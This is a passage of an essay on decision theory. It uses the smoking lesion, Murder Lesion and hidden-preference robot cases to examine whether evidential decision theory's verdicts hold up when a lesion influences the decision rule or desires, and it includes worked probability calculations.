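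Before she acts, an agent who has heard of the correlation and is certain that she has the desire assigns a probability of 0.9 to having the lesion. Smoking would show that she reasons like most people with the lesion and raise the probability to about 0.95, while abstaining would lower it to about 0.79. The difference is 0.16, so EDT's margin for smoking is $10 - 16 = -6$, and EDT recommends abstaining even though she has recognised the tickle. The figures are consistent with one another, because the people in this position who follow EDT do abstain, and their abstaining is what makes abstaining good news. If the lesion had a weaker effect on reasoning, 60% against 40%, the difference would be about 0.07 and EDT would recommend smoking, so a very slight influence on the rule wouldn't matter here.

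### A population with the same beliefs and desires

Neal tells a story to show that a lesion could work through the decision rule alone. In the past, everyone believed that smoking and cancer were correlated but that smoking wasn't the cause. In fact, there was no correlation. Everyone also wanted to smoke, though much less than they wanted to avoid cancer. Although they shared these beliefs and desires, some smoked and others refrained. Later research established that there was now a correlation. A trial that randomly assigned people to smoke or not to smoke found no difference in their cancer rates, so the correlation wasn't causal. Interviews found no difference between smokers and non-smokers in their beliefs or desires about smoking. Everyone now knows all of this.

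The only explanation Neal sees is that something influences both whether people get cancer and whether they use, consciously or not, a rule that leads them to smoke. He calls this the "smoking lesion affecting decision rule" problem. He admits that the story is implausible, but he doesn't think it is much more implausible than the usual one.

With the base figures, in a town of 1,000 people, 410 of the 500 smokers would get cancer, compared with 90 of the 500 abstainers. In the trial, though, half of each group has the lesion, and the cancer rate in both groups is 50%.

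The story needs something like the false belief at the start. If nobody had believed in a correlation, the EDT followers would have smoked along with everyone else, and no correlation would have appeared. Once they believed in one strongly enough, they abstained, and because most of them didn't have the lesion, their abstaining made the belief true. With the base figures, any believed difference above 0.1 between the cancer risks of smokers and abstainers produces a real difference of 0.64, while anything below 0.1 produces none. The population therefore has two stable states with the same lesion and the same desires, one in which everybody smokes and one in which half the people abstain. The false belief puts the population in the second state, and accurate research keeps it there by confirming the correlation.

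Neal uses the same device elsewhere in his paper, in what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. There the predictor makes a single prediction for everyone, based on what most people in the population choose. Participants are told how large the majority is, but not which choice it favours. To find a figure that will be true when people believe it, the predictor must first give test subjects a figure that may be false, see what they do, and adjust it until the announced majority matches the real one. Although this procedure starts with deception, the participants who eventually face the problem are correctly informed.

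The town doesn't need 500 abstainers, so the example can work even if almost everyone thinks one should smoke in the usual version of the problem. Suppose 99% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 90% of people without it. Nearly 95% of the town then smokes. The probability of the lesion is 0.52 for a smoker and 0.09 for an abstainer, and this difference of 0.43 is still far more than enough to make naive EDT recommend abstaining. It is also plausible that some people would abstain. Neal cites the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who found that people facing uncertainty sometimes choose as if their choice could affect something already settled, which they called quasi-magical thinking.

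The story is therefore coherent as a description of a population. It doesn't require anyone to hold contradictory beliefs, and the behaviour it describes would keep producing the statistics that people believe. The remaining assumption is that a physical condition can affect how people reason about a choice without changing their beliefs or desires about it. Neal points to brain injuries and strokes as evidence that physical changes can profoundly affect thinking. He also argues that groups of people differ on average in almost everything, including how much they like popcorn and how often they tap their toes to music, so it would be a coincidence if they didn't also differ in how often they take one box in Newcomb's problem. Neal offers this as an appeal to common sense. It makes a link between physical traits and decision rules likely, but it doesn't establish how strong the link would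 be or whether any such trait also causes cancer.

### How anyone could tell that the rule is what varies

The randomised trial in the story shows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. It can't show that the lesion works through the decision rule, because the result would be the same if the lesion worked through desire. The evidence that the lesion works through the rule has to come from the interviews.

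People's reports of their desires can be useful evidence even though people often misjudge what they want. Suppose every smoker had a desire to smoke and no abstainer did, and people reported their desires correctly only 80% of the time, with random errors. Then 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers would report the desire, and a survey of a few hundred people would easily detect the difference. So one person's introspection may be too unreliable for the tickle defence even when the average of many people's reports is good enough to compare two groups. The errors would have to be systematic to hide a real difference completely, for example if abstainers who had never liked tobacco claimed that they longed for it and were resisting.

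The *strength* of a desire is harder to discover by asking. Suppose everyone in the town follows naive EDT and believes in the difference of 0.64. Each person then smokes if the pleasure is worth more than 64 to her. If the lesion raises the pleasure from 10 to 70 in most of the people who have it, those people will smoke and the others won't. Yet everyone will truthfully tell an interviewer that they want to smoke but want even more to avoid cancer. The interviews would match Neal's story, even though a difference in desire would explain who smokes. Neal stipulates that desires don't differ, so this doesn't show that his story is incoherent, but researchers in the town would have to measure how much people want to smoke, not just whether they want to.

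Ahmed's argument suggests a good way to tell the two kinds of lesion apart. Researchers could watch what people do in cases where EDT and CDT agree. They could see how much visitors smoke if they have never heard of the correlation, or how much the townspeople would pay for a new kind of cigarette that tastes the same but that everyone knows has no statistical connection with cancer. If people with the lesion still smoke more or pay more, the lesion affects desire, or at least something other than the choice between the two theories. If the difference disappears, that suggests the lesion affects the decision rule.

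The researchers could also look at a case where the theories disagree but tobacco isn't involved, such as Newcomb's problem with money. A lesion that makes people follow CDT should make them take both boxes more often, while a lesion that makes cigarettes more enjoyable should have no effect on this choice. A lesion with both effects, like the one with the 70% and 30% figures, would show up in both tests. Neither test is foolproof. Neal allows that people with the same beliefs and desires might choose differently because some of them apply their rule badly, so a lesion that made people careless could look like one that changed their theory. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need to see whether people made similar mistakes in problems where the right answer isn't disputed.

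### What Ahmed allows in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Neal finds it odd that Ahmed rules out a cause that works through the decision rule in the smoking lesion, because Ahmed seems to accept one when he discusses the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Neal's example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue (Alice and Bob in Ahmed's), have each arranged for a million dollars to go to the other. Each can secretly change this at the last minute to a thousand dollars for herself. Changing it is dominant. But if Alice thinks that she and Sue are alike, cooperating, which means leaving the payment alone, is evidence that Sue will cooperate too. This evidence can be weak. If cooperating raises Alice's probability that Sue will cooperate by some amount, and not cooperating lowers it by the same amount, then under EDT Alice should cooperate as long as that amount is more than 0.0005.

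Ahmed grants that the tickle defence would break this connection if the shared cause worked by giving Alice an *inclination* that she could notice. But she might instead think that she and the other player share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation". Then knowing her initial beliefs and desires, and which way she was leaning halfway through, wouldn't screen off her act from the other player's. She would also have to know where her deliberation would end, which she can find out only by deciding.

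The suggestion that the players share a *decision rule* is Neal's gloss, offered as an example of what a common cause might affect. Ahmed doesn't say it here. A chancy mechanism might work quite differently from a lesion that makes people follow CDT. It might simply lead from the same beliefs and desires sometimes to one choice and sometimes to the other.

Sharing such a process wouldn't be enough, though. As Neal points out about his own version, if Alice knows how likely people like her are to cooperate, and knows that each of them chooses independently, her own choice gives her no evidence about Sue's. There must be something about the shared process that she doesn't know, such as how often it ends in cooperation. Her choice is then evidence about the process, as a sample of one. Neal calculates that EDT recommends cooperating as long as what she already knows is equivalent to having watched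 fewer than about 1,000 earlier embezzlers, half of whom cooperated.

Ahmed is not necessarily inconsistent. His argument about the smoking lesion relies on smokers who have never heard of the correlation, and he can say that a shared mechanism of deliberation either meets that requirement or doesn't have to. But he can't treat beliefs and desires, and a preference for EDT or CDT, as the only two ways a lesion could lead someone to smoke. If the chancy mechanism counts as a decision rule, he has allowed that a common cause can act through the rule. If it doesn't, his discussion of the smoking lesion has left out a third possibility.

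The omission matters because a lesion could act on the same sort of mechanism. Suppose that, among people who like smoking, those with the lesion decide to smoke 82% of the time when they deliberate about it, and those without it 18% of the time. Suppose also that this doesn't depend on whether they have heard of any correlation, because some of them tend to give in to a pleasure they're considering and others tend to hold back. People with the lesion would then smoke more even where EDT and CDT agree, as Ahmed says they must if the lesion is realistic. An agent who knew all her beliefs and desires would still put her probability of having the lesion at 0.5 until she decided, then at 0.82 if she chose to smoke and 0.18 if she didn't.

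Ahmed's argument doesn't apply to this lesion, because he considers only rules that agree whenever EDT and CDT agree, and people decide in many other ways. But someone whose deliberation can end either way doesn't reliably do what either EDT or CDT recommends.

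## Whether "what would this theory do?" has an answer when the lesion selects the theory

If an agent does reliably follow one of the theories, the second half of the dilemma in Nozick's note applies again. If we stipulate that she follows EDT, for example, it is hard to see how her act could still be a sign of a lesion that makes people follow CDT.

### The argument that the problem is ill-posed

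Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls the smoking lesion problem ill-posed for roughly this reason. In the story, people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. Demski thinks this can't be true of people who follow EDT, since EDT followers aren't inclined to smoke in a problem like this one. The charge is very brief, and similar remarks had been circulating in online forums since at least 2013. Written out for the lesion affecting decision rule, the argument goes like this:

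1. To ask what EDT would do is to suppose an agent who follows EDT.
2. EDT, together with her beliefs and desires, settles what she does.
3. Everyone in the story has the same beliefs and desires, so all EDT followers do the same thing, with or without the lesion.
4. Among EDT followers, then, the lesion makes no difference to smoking.
5. But in the story the lesion makes the agent more likely to smoke. So she can't be an EDT follower, and the question of what EDT would do has no answer.

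Whether EDT determines her act depends on what a decision theory is. *Decision Theories*, a 2012 introduction by the forum user orthonormal, describes one as an algorithm that takes the agent's knowledge and goals as inputs and outputs an act. Two people who run the same algorithm on the same inputs should get the same output, whatever lesions they have.

The same argument works for CDT. All CDT followers with these beliefs and desires smoke, so the lesion makes no difference among them either. This doesn't affect their decision, because it never depended on whether smoking is evidence of the lesion.

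Demski's version is also circular. EDT followers avoid smoking because smoking is a sign of the lesion. If everybody followed EDT and nobody smoked, smoking wouldn't be a sign of anything, and they would lose their reason to abstain. So we can't assume that EDT followers abstain and then use this to show that there is no correlation.

### Slips, mistakes and ties

People who follow a theory don't always do what it recommends. Suppose everyone follows EDT and decides to abstain, but 2% of people with the lesion absent-mindedly light a cigarette anyway, compared with 1% of people without it. Two-thirds of the smokers then have the lesion, compared with just under half of the abstainers. That difference of about 0.17 is enough for EDT to recommend abstaining by a margin of 7. So EDT gives a definite answer even though everyone in this population follows it and the lesion affects who smokes.

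Ahmed would presumably object, as he did to van Fraassen, that an agent chooses whether to *try* to smoke, and that an absent-minded slip isn't a choice. But the lesion could make people bad at arithmetic instead. If 2% of people with the lesion get the expected utilities wrong and decide to smoke, compared with 1% of people without it, then the decision itself is evidence of the lesion, and the figures are the same as before. The argument for ill-posedness therefore works only if the theory's followers don't make mistakes, or if their mistakes have nothing to do with the lesion.

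Ties are a problem for the argument even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose everyone follows EDT perfectly, and that 55% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 45% of people without it. Then

$$V(\text{smoke}) = 0.55 \times (-90) + 0.45 \times 10 = -45$$

$$V(\text{abstain}) = 0.45 \times (-100) + 0.55 \times 0 = -45$$

and EDT permits either act. Something other than EDT has to break the tie, and it could be the lesion. Strictly speaking, this refutes the claim that the lesion can't make a difference among perfect EDT followers with the same beliefs and desires. It isn't much of a rescue, though. The tie exists only if the difference between the two probabilities is exactly 0.1. With the difference of 0.64 in the base figures, EDT forbids smoking, and perfect followers who all had those probabilities would never smoke.

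### Statistics about other people

If the correlation is strong, the argument is right that the lesion makes no difference among perfect EDT followers. Its last step is weaker, because although people with the lesion smoke more than people without it in the story, this can be true of a whole population without being true of the EDT followers in it.

Suppose 90% of people with the lesion follow CDT, compared with 10% of people without it, and everyone else follows EDT. The other figures are the same as before, and everyone knows them. Everyone also has a very small chance of trembling, which is the same with the lesion as without it. If the CDT followers choose to smoke and the EDT followers choose to abstain, the probabilities are approximately:

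| Group | Chance of lesion for smokers | Chance of lesion for abstainers | EDT's margin for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.9 | 0.1 | −70 |
| CDT followers | 0.9 | 0.9 | +10 |
| EDT followers | 0.1 | 0.1 | +10 |

Smoking is a strong sign of the lesion in the whole population but no sign of it within either group, because the correlation comes entirely from mixing the two groups.

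This is the basis of the *reference-class objection* to the usual verdict on EDT. A naive EDT follower treats herself as a random member of the whole population, so she expects to resemble the average smoker if she smokes. But if she knows that she follows EDT, she should compare herself with other EDT followers. An EDT follower who smokes does so because of a tremble, and trembles don't depend on the lesion. For her,

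$$V(\text{smoke}) = 0.1 \times (-90) + 0.9 \times 10 = 0$$

$$V(\text{abstain}) = 0.1 \times (-100) + 0.9 \times 0 = -10$$

and EDT recommends smoking.

If all the EDT followers know which rule they follow, they will all work this out. So the table describes a population that can't last, because it assumes that EDT followers abstain, and under that assumption EDT recommends smoking. The only self-consistent outcome is that everyone smokes. The lesion still influences which theory people follow, but it no longer influences who smokes, so the correlation disappears.

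The problem is ill-posed for these agents if the story requires the correlation to hold in a population where everyone knows their own rule. But the agent might know her rule while most EDT followers are unaware of theirs and abstain, which would preserve the correlation. EDT would then recommend smoking to her, and the only false part of the story would be the assumption that *her* smoking is evidence of the lesion. So, leaving aside ties and lesion-related mistakes, these three claims can't all be true: she follows EDT, she knows what rule, beliefs and desires she has, and her act gives her evidence about the lesion. Any two of them can be true together.

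Critics of EDT reply that the reference-class objection would let an EDT follower ignore any statistics she disliked. For example, few people who have drunk bleach were careful followers of EDT, but she shouldn't conclude that bleach is safe for her. I think this reply can be answered, because bleach burns the throat of anyone who swallows it, whatever led her to do so. An EDT follower should therefore expect the correlation between bleach and burns to hold among EDT followers too. But she should expect the correlation between smoking and the lesion to vanish among them, because she knows it arises from differences in people's decision rules.

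The critics are right that an EDT follower needs to know where a correlation comes from, and this is usually causal knowledge. If no EDT follower has ever deliberately smoked, there may be no statistics about what happens to those who do. She then has to rely on what she knows about how the lesion works, or on trembles, where followers smoke by mistake and so provide a small natural experiment. But EDT lets her use causal knowledge to form her probabilities. It only leaves causation out of the formula she then applies to them.

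### An agent who isn't sure which rule she follows

Now suppose the EDT followers compare acts by their news value, as EDT requires, but don't know which rule they follow. Each thinks she is as likely to follow CDT as EDT. The right reference class is then the whole population, and there are two self-consistent outcomes, as in Neal's town.

In the first, the EDT followers abstain, because smoking is worth $0.9 \times (-90) + 0.1 \times 10 = -80$ and abstaining is worth −10. In the second, everyone smokes except people who tremble, so neither act is evidence of anything, and smoking is worth −40 while abstaining is worth −50.

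A small deviation can overturn the second outcome. Suppose people tremble 1% of the time and one in every hundred EDT followers deliberately abstains. Abstaining is then a sign of following EDT, and so of not having the lesion. The difference between the two probabilities rises to about 0.13, and EDT now recommends that the other ninety-nine abstain too. The first outcome is much more stable, since the difference would still be above 0.5 even if half the EDT followers took up smoking.

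So EDT alone doesn't settle what an agent in this position does, because she also needs to know what the others are doing. But she can infer this from the usual story, in which smoking is correlated with the lesion, since that correlation holds only if the EDT followers abstain. The question of what EDT would do therefore has an answer, which is to abstain.

Between the agent who knows her rule and the agent who has no idea, there are agents who are fairly sure. The table shows what EDT recommends to one of them when people tremble 1% of the time and other EDT followers in her position abstain:

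| Her probability that she follows CDT | Chance of lesion if she smokes | Chance of lesion if she abstains | EDT's margin for smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | +10 |
| 0.1% | 0.17 | 0.10 | +3 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.10 | −30 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.10 | −63 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.11 | −68 |

EDT switches to abstaining once her doubt that she follows EDT exceeds about 0.14%. The threshold is so low because an EDT follower would be very unlikely to smoke. If she found herself smoking, being a CDT follower would be a good explanation, even if she had thought it unlikely beforehand. EDT's recommendation depends on how her doubt compares with her chance of trembling, so if trembles were rarer, she would have to be even surer of her rule.

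The argument for ill-posedness therefore has the same weakness as the tickle defence. It works only for agents with almost perfect self-knowledge. Even if nobody can carry out an EDT calculation without noticing, many people choose without calculating anything, and in Neal's story the rule may be unconscious. Someone who does calculate could still wonder whether the calculation is what moves her, or whether she would have lit the cigarette whatever the answer was. Requiring her to be 99.86% sure about this seems too demanding.

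### Advice for someone who follows another theory

The argument begins by taking "what would EDT do?" to be about someone who follows EDT. We can also ask what EDT *recommends* to someone, whichever rule she follows, and to answer that we need only her credences and utilities. Levinstein and Soares (2020) note in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that decision theories prescribe which action an agent should perform, not which algorithm she should have.

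A CDT follower in the mixed population who knows that she follows CDT is 90% sure that she has the lesion, whatever she does. Smoking has an expected value of −80 and abstaining −90, so EDT recommends smoking, which she was going to do anyway. If she instead has no idea which rule she follows, and the EDT followers in the population abstain, EDT recommends abstaining. She will still smoke because she follows CDT, but EDT can recommend an act that she won't perform, just as a doctor can give sound advice to a patient who is going to ignore it.

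Whether she can take the advice depends on what the lesion does. In the forum discussion *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT*, a commenter argues that if the lesion affects a person's ability to reason, the question is ill defined, because she may be unable to carry out some strategies, or may carry them out only with some probability. This is true of a lesion that forces her to smoke, since she then has only one option and no theory's advice is useful to her. But a lesion that makes CDT seem convincing leaves her able to put the cigarette down. She won't do it, because she thinks the argument for smoking is better, but that doesn't remove the option, or nobody would ever have more than one.

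Accepting EDT's advice can change the advice in this case. Suppose an agent who doesn't know which rule she follows learns that EDT recommends abstaining, and she finds this persuasive. If her reaction makes her certain that she follows EDT, her probability of having the lesion is 0.1 whatever she does, and EDT recommends smoking. But if she then notices that she is becoming inclined to smoke, she may start to suspect that she was a CDT follower all along, and a suspicion of 1% is enough for EDT to recommend abstaining again.

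The same puzzle comes up in *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, a forum discussion of a version in which the common cause is a king's lack of charisma. Uncharismatic kings are more likely to send for other men's wives and more likely to be overthrown, but sending for the wives doesn't cause the overthrow. A commenter asks whether adopting a certain decision theory could make a king retroactively charismatic. It couldn't, but if charisma influences how kings reason, as another commenter suggests, a king who finds himself persuaded by a theory has learned something about his charisma. He can learn this before he acts, and his act may then give him no further evidence about it.

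The recommendation is still meaningful, because EDT has a definite answer for the credences the agent has at each point. Those credences change as she discovers how she responds to arguments, so we have to say which stage we are asking about.

### Murder Lesion

Demski mentions that another case, Murder Lesion, has a similar fault. The philosopher Andy Egan invented it as a counterexample to CDT, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* defends CDT against it. An agent is pointing a gun at a despot and must decide whether to shoot. One person in five has a lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit. In Levinstein and Soares's version, hitting the despot is worth +10, missing him is worth −30 because he takes revenge on the country, and not shooting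 is worth 0.

Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so under naive EDT shooting is worth about −17 and she shouldn't do it. A CDT follower starts with a probability of 0.2 that she has the lesion, which makes shooting worth +2. But as she becomes more confident that she'll shoot, the lesion seems more likely, and once its probability reaches 0.25 she is indifferent.

Levinstein and Soares ask how a follower of functional decision theory (FDT), the theory they propose, would see the case. An FDT follower chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. They treat FDT as a mathematical function whose inputs, the agent's probabilities, utilities and causal picture of the world, fix its output. A causal diagram with an arrow from the lesion to this output would therefore be wrong, because a lesion can't change the value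 of a function any more than it can change the product of seven and eight. The lesion can affect whether a person acts on that output.

Demski takes this to show that Murder Lesion is ill-posed. Soares and Levinstein's workshop paper (2017) and its later journal version use a milder word, *underspecified*. On their view, the case description leaves out how the lesion and FDT jointly produce the act, and different ways of filling this in give different problems with different correct answers.

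They work out one way. Everybody has one of two algorithms. The first shoots automatically with probability $y$, whatever FDT recommends, and the other abstains automatically with probability $y$. The rest of the time, both do what FDT recommends. A person with the lesion has the shooting algorithm with probability $x$, and a person without the lesion has the abstaining algorithm with probability $x$. FDT's recommendation matters only when it controls the act, and in this version that is equally likely with or without the lesion. The expected gain from recommending that she shoot is then

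$$(1-y)\,\big[0.2 \times (-30) + 0.8 \times 10\big] = 2 - 2y$$

which is positive unless FDT never has control. So FDT recommends shooting.

This answers the question of what FDT would do, but it changes the statistics. If FDT recommends shooting, the only people who don't shoot are those who abstain automatically. To match the original story, they must make up 20% of people with the lesion and 90% of people without it:

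$$(1-x)\,y = 0.2 \qquad\qquad x\,y = 0.9$$

Adding the two equations gives $y = 1.1$, which is impossible for a probability. The original figures would fit if FDT recommended abstaining (with $y = 0.9$ and $x = 8/9$), but it doesn't. Demski sees the same kind of conflict in the smoking lesion. The statistics are possible only if the theory's followers do something the theory tells them not to.

Other ways of filling in the details avoid the conflict. Suppose FDT controls 5% of people in each group. Of the people with the lesion, another 75% automatically shoot and 20% automatically abstain. Of the people without it, 5% automatically shoot and 90% automatically abstain. FDT still recommends shooting, and now 80% of people with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of people without it, as in the story. Or suppose everyone who doesn't automatically abstain listens to FDT. Two-thirds of the people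 whom FDT controls then have the lesion, so it recommends abstaining, and nobody shoots.

Murder Lesion therefore has an answer under some of these descriptions and is inconsistent with its own figures under others. It seems better to call both Murder Lesion and the smoking lesion "underspecified".

### Three readings of the lesion

In the forum discussion of orthonormal's introduction, a commenter distinguished three ways the smoking lesion could work. It could make people more likely to use a theory that leads them to smoke, affect only irrational people, or change how much people enjoy smoking.

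If the lesion changes the theory that people use, the answer depends on what the agent knows, as in the mixed population. EDT recommends smoking to a follower who is sure of her rule, and abstaining to one who isn't, provided that the correlation in the story is real. The commenter, however, describes a lesion that attracts people to *any* theory that leads to smoking. If EDT recommends smoking to people who know they follow it, then for them following EDT is also a symptom of the lesion. But even if this makes such a person 90% sure that she has the lesion, her act doesn't change that probability, so EDT still recommends smoking. The commenter advises using a theory that makes one abstain, but EDT as Levinstein and Soares describe it gives no advice about which theory to have.

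The problem seems easy if the lesion affects only people who don't deliberate. An agent who is deliberating knows that the lesion isn't influencing her choice, so smoking is no evidence that she has it, and she may as well smoke. The commenter in *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* similarly argues that a decision to smoke can be correlated with cancer in general but not when it results from reasoning. He adds that "the result of reasoning" needs a more precise definition, since every decision involves some sort of reasoning.

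The lack of precision matters because people rationalise. Suppose that among people who act on impulse, 82% of those with the lesion smoke, compared with 18% of those without it. All deliberators make the same choice, apart from a 1% chance of trembling, and the lesion doesn't affect who deliberates. An agent who has worked through the expected utilities is 95% sure that her deliberation controls what she does. If the deliberators smoke, most of the people in her position who abstain are acting on impulse. Only about a quarter of the abstainers have the lesion, compared with half of the smokers, so EDT recommends abstaining after all. She would have to be slightly more than 99% sure that her deliberation controls what she does before EDT recommended smoking.

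If the lesion changes how much people enjoy smoking, the argument for ill-posedness fails even for agents who know themselves perfectly. Suppose everyone follows EDT and knows their own rule and desires. Smoking is worth +10 to 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of those without it, and −10 to everyone else. The tickle defence applies to all of them, so those who enjoy smoking smoke and those who dislike it abstain. As a result, 90% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. These are the same statistics as in the mixed population where EDT followers abstain, even though nobody in this population follows CDT.

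So Demski's charge doesn't hold for a lesion that affects desire, because EDT followers with different desires can act differently. But such a lesion would make a poor counterexample to EDT, since the followers who enjoy smoking all smoke. To get a counterexample, Demski keeps the lesion's effect on desire but supposes that the agents, who follow a fixed theory, don't know what they want.

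## Agents that follow a fixed theory but do not know their own preferences

In Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, the agents are robots with two parts. An "epistemic module" holds the robot's beliefs about the world, and a "decision module" combines those beliefs with the robot's utilities to calculate how good each act is. The epistemic module has no access to the utilities or to the decision module's use of them. So a robot acts on its preferences but can't notice them as a "tickle", or felt urge. It can learn about them only by inference from its own acts.

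All the robots follow the same decision theory and differ only in their preferences, so the worry that a lesion selects the theory does not arise.

### The hunter and the smoking robots

A factory has produced equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because getting something to smoke costs them a little. Every robot values its own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether it smokes or not. The robots know all this, but they can't see the list.

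| | Hunter destroys the robot | Hunter leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

The smoke-lovers' payoffs are the same as the base figures for the smoking lesion. The hunter never leaves a smoke-lover alone, so two of those four payoffs never occur, but a smoke-lover still uses them in its calculations because it doesn't know its type.

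Suppose all the robots follow EDT and tremble at a very small rate (Demski calls this exploration). Let $L$ now stand for being a smoke-lover. The payoffs are unchanged, so EDT still favours smoking for a smoke-lover only if $P(L \mid \text{smoke})$ exceeds $P(L \mid \text{abstain})$ by less than 0.1.

If robots smoked only when they trembled, smoking would not be evidence of anything, so all the smoke-lovers would start smoking. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked, nearly all smokers and almost no abstainers would be smoke-lovers. Smoking would then be very bad news, so the smoke-lovers would all stop. The population can settle only where the difference is exactly 0.1.

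Let the smoke-lovers smoke $k$ times as often as the tremble rate, while the others smoke only by trembling. The chance that a smoker is a smoke-lover is then $k/(k+1)$. Almost everyone abstains, so the chance that an abstainer is a smoke-lover stays at about 0.5. The difference is 0.1 when

$$\frac{k}{k+1} = 0.6, \qquad k = 1.5$$

With 10,000 robots of each type and a tremble rate of 1%, about 150 smoke-lovers and about 100 of the other robots smoke. Smoke-lovers value smoking and abstaining at about −50 each. The other robots value smoking at −61 and abstaining at −50, so they smoke only when they tremble.

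Demski suggests that slight noise in the robots' calculations could produce this mixture. When the two acts are almost equally good, the noise leads a few smoke-lovers to smoke. If too many do, smoking becomes worse news and the number who smoke drops again.

CDT smoke-lovers smoke. For them, smoking is worth −40 and abstaining −50, as in the original problem. The hunter destroys the same robots as before, but each CDT smoke-lover gets its 10 units of pleasure first, while almost none of the EDT smoke-lovers do.

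This answers the objection that the problem is ill-posed, because everyone follows EDT, nobody miscalculates in a way that depends on the hunter's list, and smoking is a sign of being on it. A tie between smoking and abstaining would be a coincidence in the usual smoking lesion problem, but here the robots' own choices produce one. The drawback is that the correlation is now 0.6 against 0.5, far weaker than the 0.82 against 0.18 of the base figures, and EDT no longer forbids smoking. It still wrongly rates smoking as no better than abstaining, when smoking is better by 10.

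Demski also considers *updateless* EDT, in which the agent uses EDT once, at the start of its life, to choose a policy for everything that follows. This doesn't help, because a robot can't see its utilities at the start either. One commenter suggested that all the robots might choose to turn themselves into CDT robots that consult their hidden utilities. Demski replied that the robots that dislike smoking would refuse, and the commenter agreed. Such a robot thinks it may well be a smoke-lover, in which case its CDT successor would smoke, which is a small loss by the robot's actual utilities. It would rather write a dislike of smoking into its successor explicitly, but doing so would reveal its type.

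### An act that CDT declines

Another commenter argued that robots' ignorance of their own preferences is an equally good objection to CDT. In this second problem, the hunter still destroys all the smoke-lovers, but the robots no longer mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure and then makes it ill, a loss of 100 units unless the hunter destroys it first. A smoke-lover therefore wants to smoke only if the hunter is coming. The other robots value smoking at −100 whether or not the hunter comes, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot.

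The hunter *is* coming for every smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover that smokes gains 10. But a CDT smoke-lover thinks it has only an even chance of being one, and it calculates

$$U(\text{smoke}) = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-90) = -40$$

against 0 for abstaining, so it abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that the other type would never have a motive to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, which makes smoking worth about +10, and it smokes.

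Trembles make EDT's success less secure than the commenter suggests. For EDT to favour smoking here, more than 90% of smokers must be smoke-lovers, so smoke-lovers must smoke over nine times as often as the others. If both types smoke only by trembling, half the smokers are smoke-lovers, smoking is worth −40 under EDT too, and no smoke-lover has a reason to start. So a population of EDT robots could settle into a pattern where smoke-lovers smoke or one where they abstain. CDT smoke-lovers abstain whatever the others do.

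The case also undermines Demski's suggested rationale for CDT. On that rationale, EDT and CDT would agree for an ideal agent that could condition on every input to its decision. Real agents often can't, and CDT protects them by ignoring correlations that fuller knowledge would have screened off. In both problems, a smoke-lover that knew its own utilities would smoke. A CDT smoke-lover that doesn't know them also smokes with the first hunter, so the rationale works there, but it doesn't smoke in the second problem.

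Demski called it an excellent example and tried to devise a rule that would handle both problems. The robot treats each act as evidence about its type, then compares that act with what the alternative would have caused for a robot with those same probabilities. Demski called the difference the act's *gain*:

$$\text{Gain}(a) = E(U \mid a) - E(U \mid a, do(\bar{a}))$$

Here $do(\bar{a})$ means that the robot does the other act without treating it as further evidence. In the first problem, the gain is +10 for smoking and −10 for abstaining, so the rule correctly favors smoking. In the second, the gain from abstaining is $90 - 100\,P(L \mid \text{abstain})$, as the commenter who devised the problem pointed out. At most half of the abstainers are smoke-lovers, so this gain is at least 40, and a smoke-lover who follows the rule wrongly abstains. Demski had thought the gains would be +10 for smoking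 and 0 for abstaining, but conceded the point.

Demski also compared the rule with Jeffrey's ratifiability, which does slightly better. In the first problem, only smoking is ratifiable. In the second, a robot that has decided to smoke can be nearly sure it is a smoke-lover, provided other smoke-lovers smoke, so it stands by its decision. A robot that has decided to abstain thinks it has at most an even chance of being a smoke-lover, so it stands by its decision too. Both decisions are therefore ratifiable in the second problem, which means ratifiability allows the right act but does not require it.

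### Ignorant probabilities and informed utilities

The commenter's own explanation was that the robots' calculation is inconsistent. A smoke-lover multiplies the probability of *not* being a smoke-lover by the utility of smoking *for a smoke-lover*. The module that supplies the probabilities has no information about the robot's type, but the module that supplies the utilities in effect has that information.

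A consistently ignorant robot would pair each type's probability with that type's utilities. In the first problem it would calculate

$$V(\text{smoke}) = 0.5 \times (-90) + 0.5 \times (-1) = -45.5$$

$$V(\text{abstain}) = 0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 0 = -50$$

This assumes that the two types' utilities are on a common scale. Every robot would do the same calculation and smoke, so smoking would be no evidence about a robot's type, and EDT and CDT would agree. The table shows a smoke-lover's margin in favor of smoking under each way of calculating. The EDT figure for the second problem assumes that other smoke-lovers smoke.

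| Probabilities and utilities | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Type unknown, own utilities, CDT | +10 | −40 |
| Type unknown, own utilities, EDT | 0 | about +10 |
| Type unknown, each type's utilities | +4.5 | −45 |
| Type known, own utilities | +10 | +10 |

The explanation is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't follow that the robots should calculate the consistent way. Robots that dislike smoking would then smoke in the first problem, because they would act on an average of the two types' preferences instead of their own. The problem also depends on the inconsistency. Smoking can be a sign of a robot's desires only if those desires influence whether it smokes, and the tickle defence fails only if the robot's beliefs don't fully reflect them. Any agent that meets both conditions has the inconsistency to some degree, including a person who wants a cigarette more than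 she realises.

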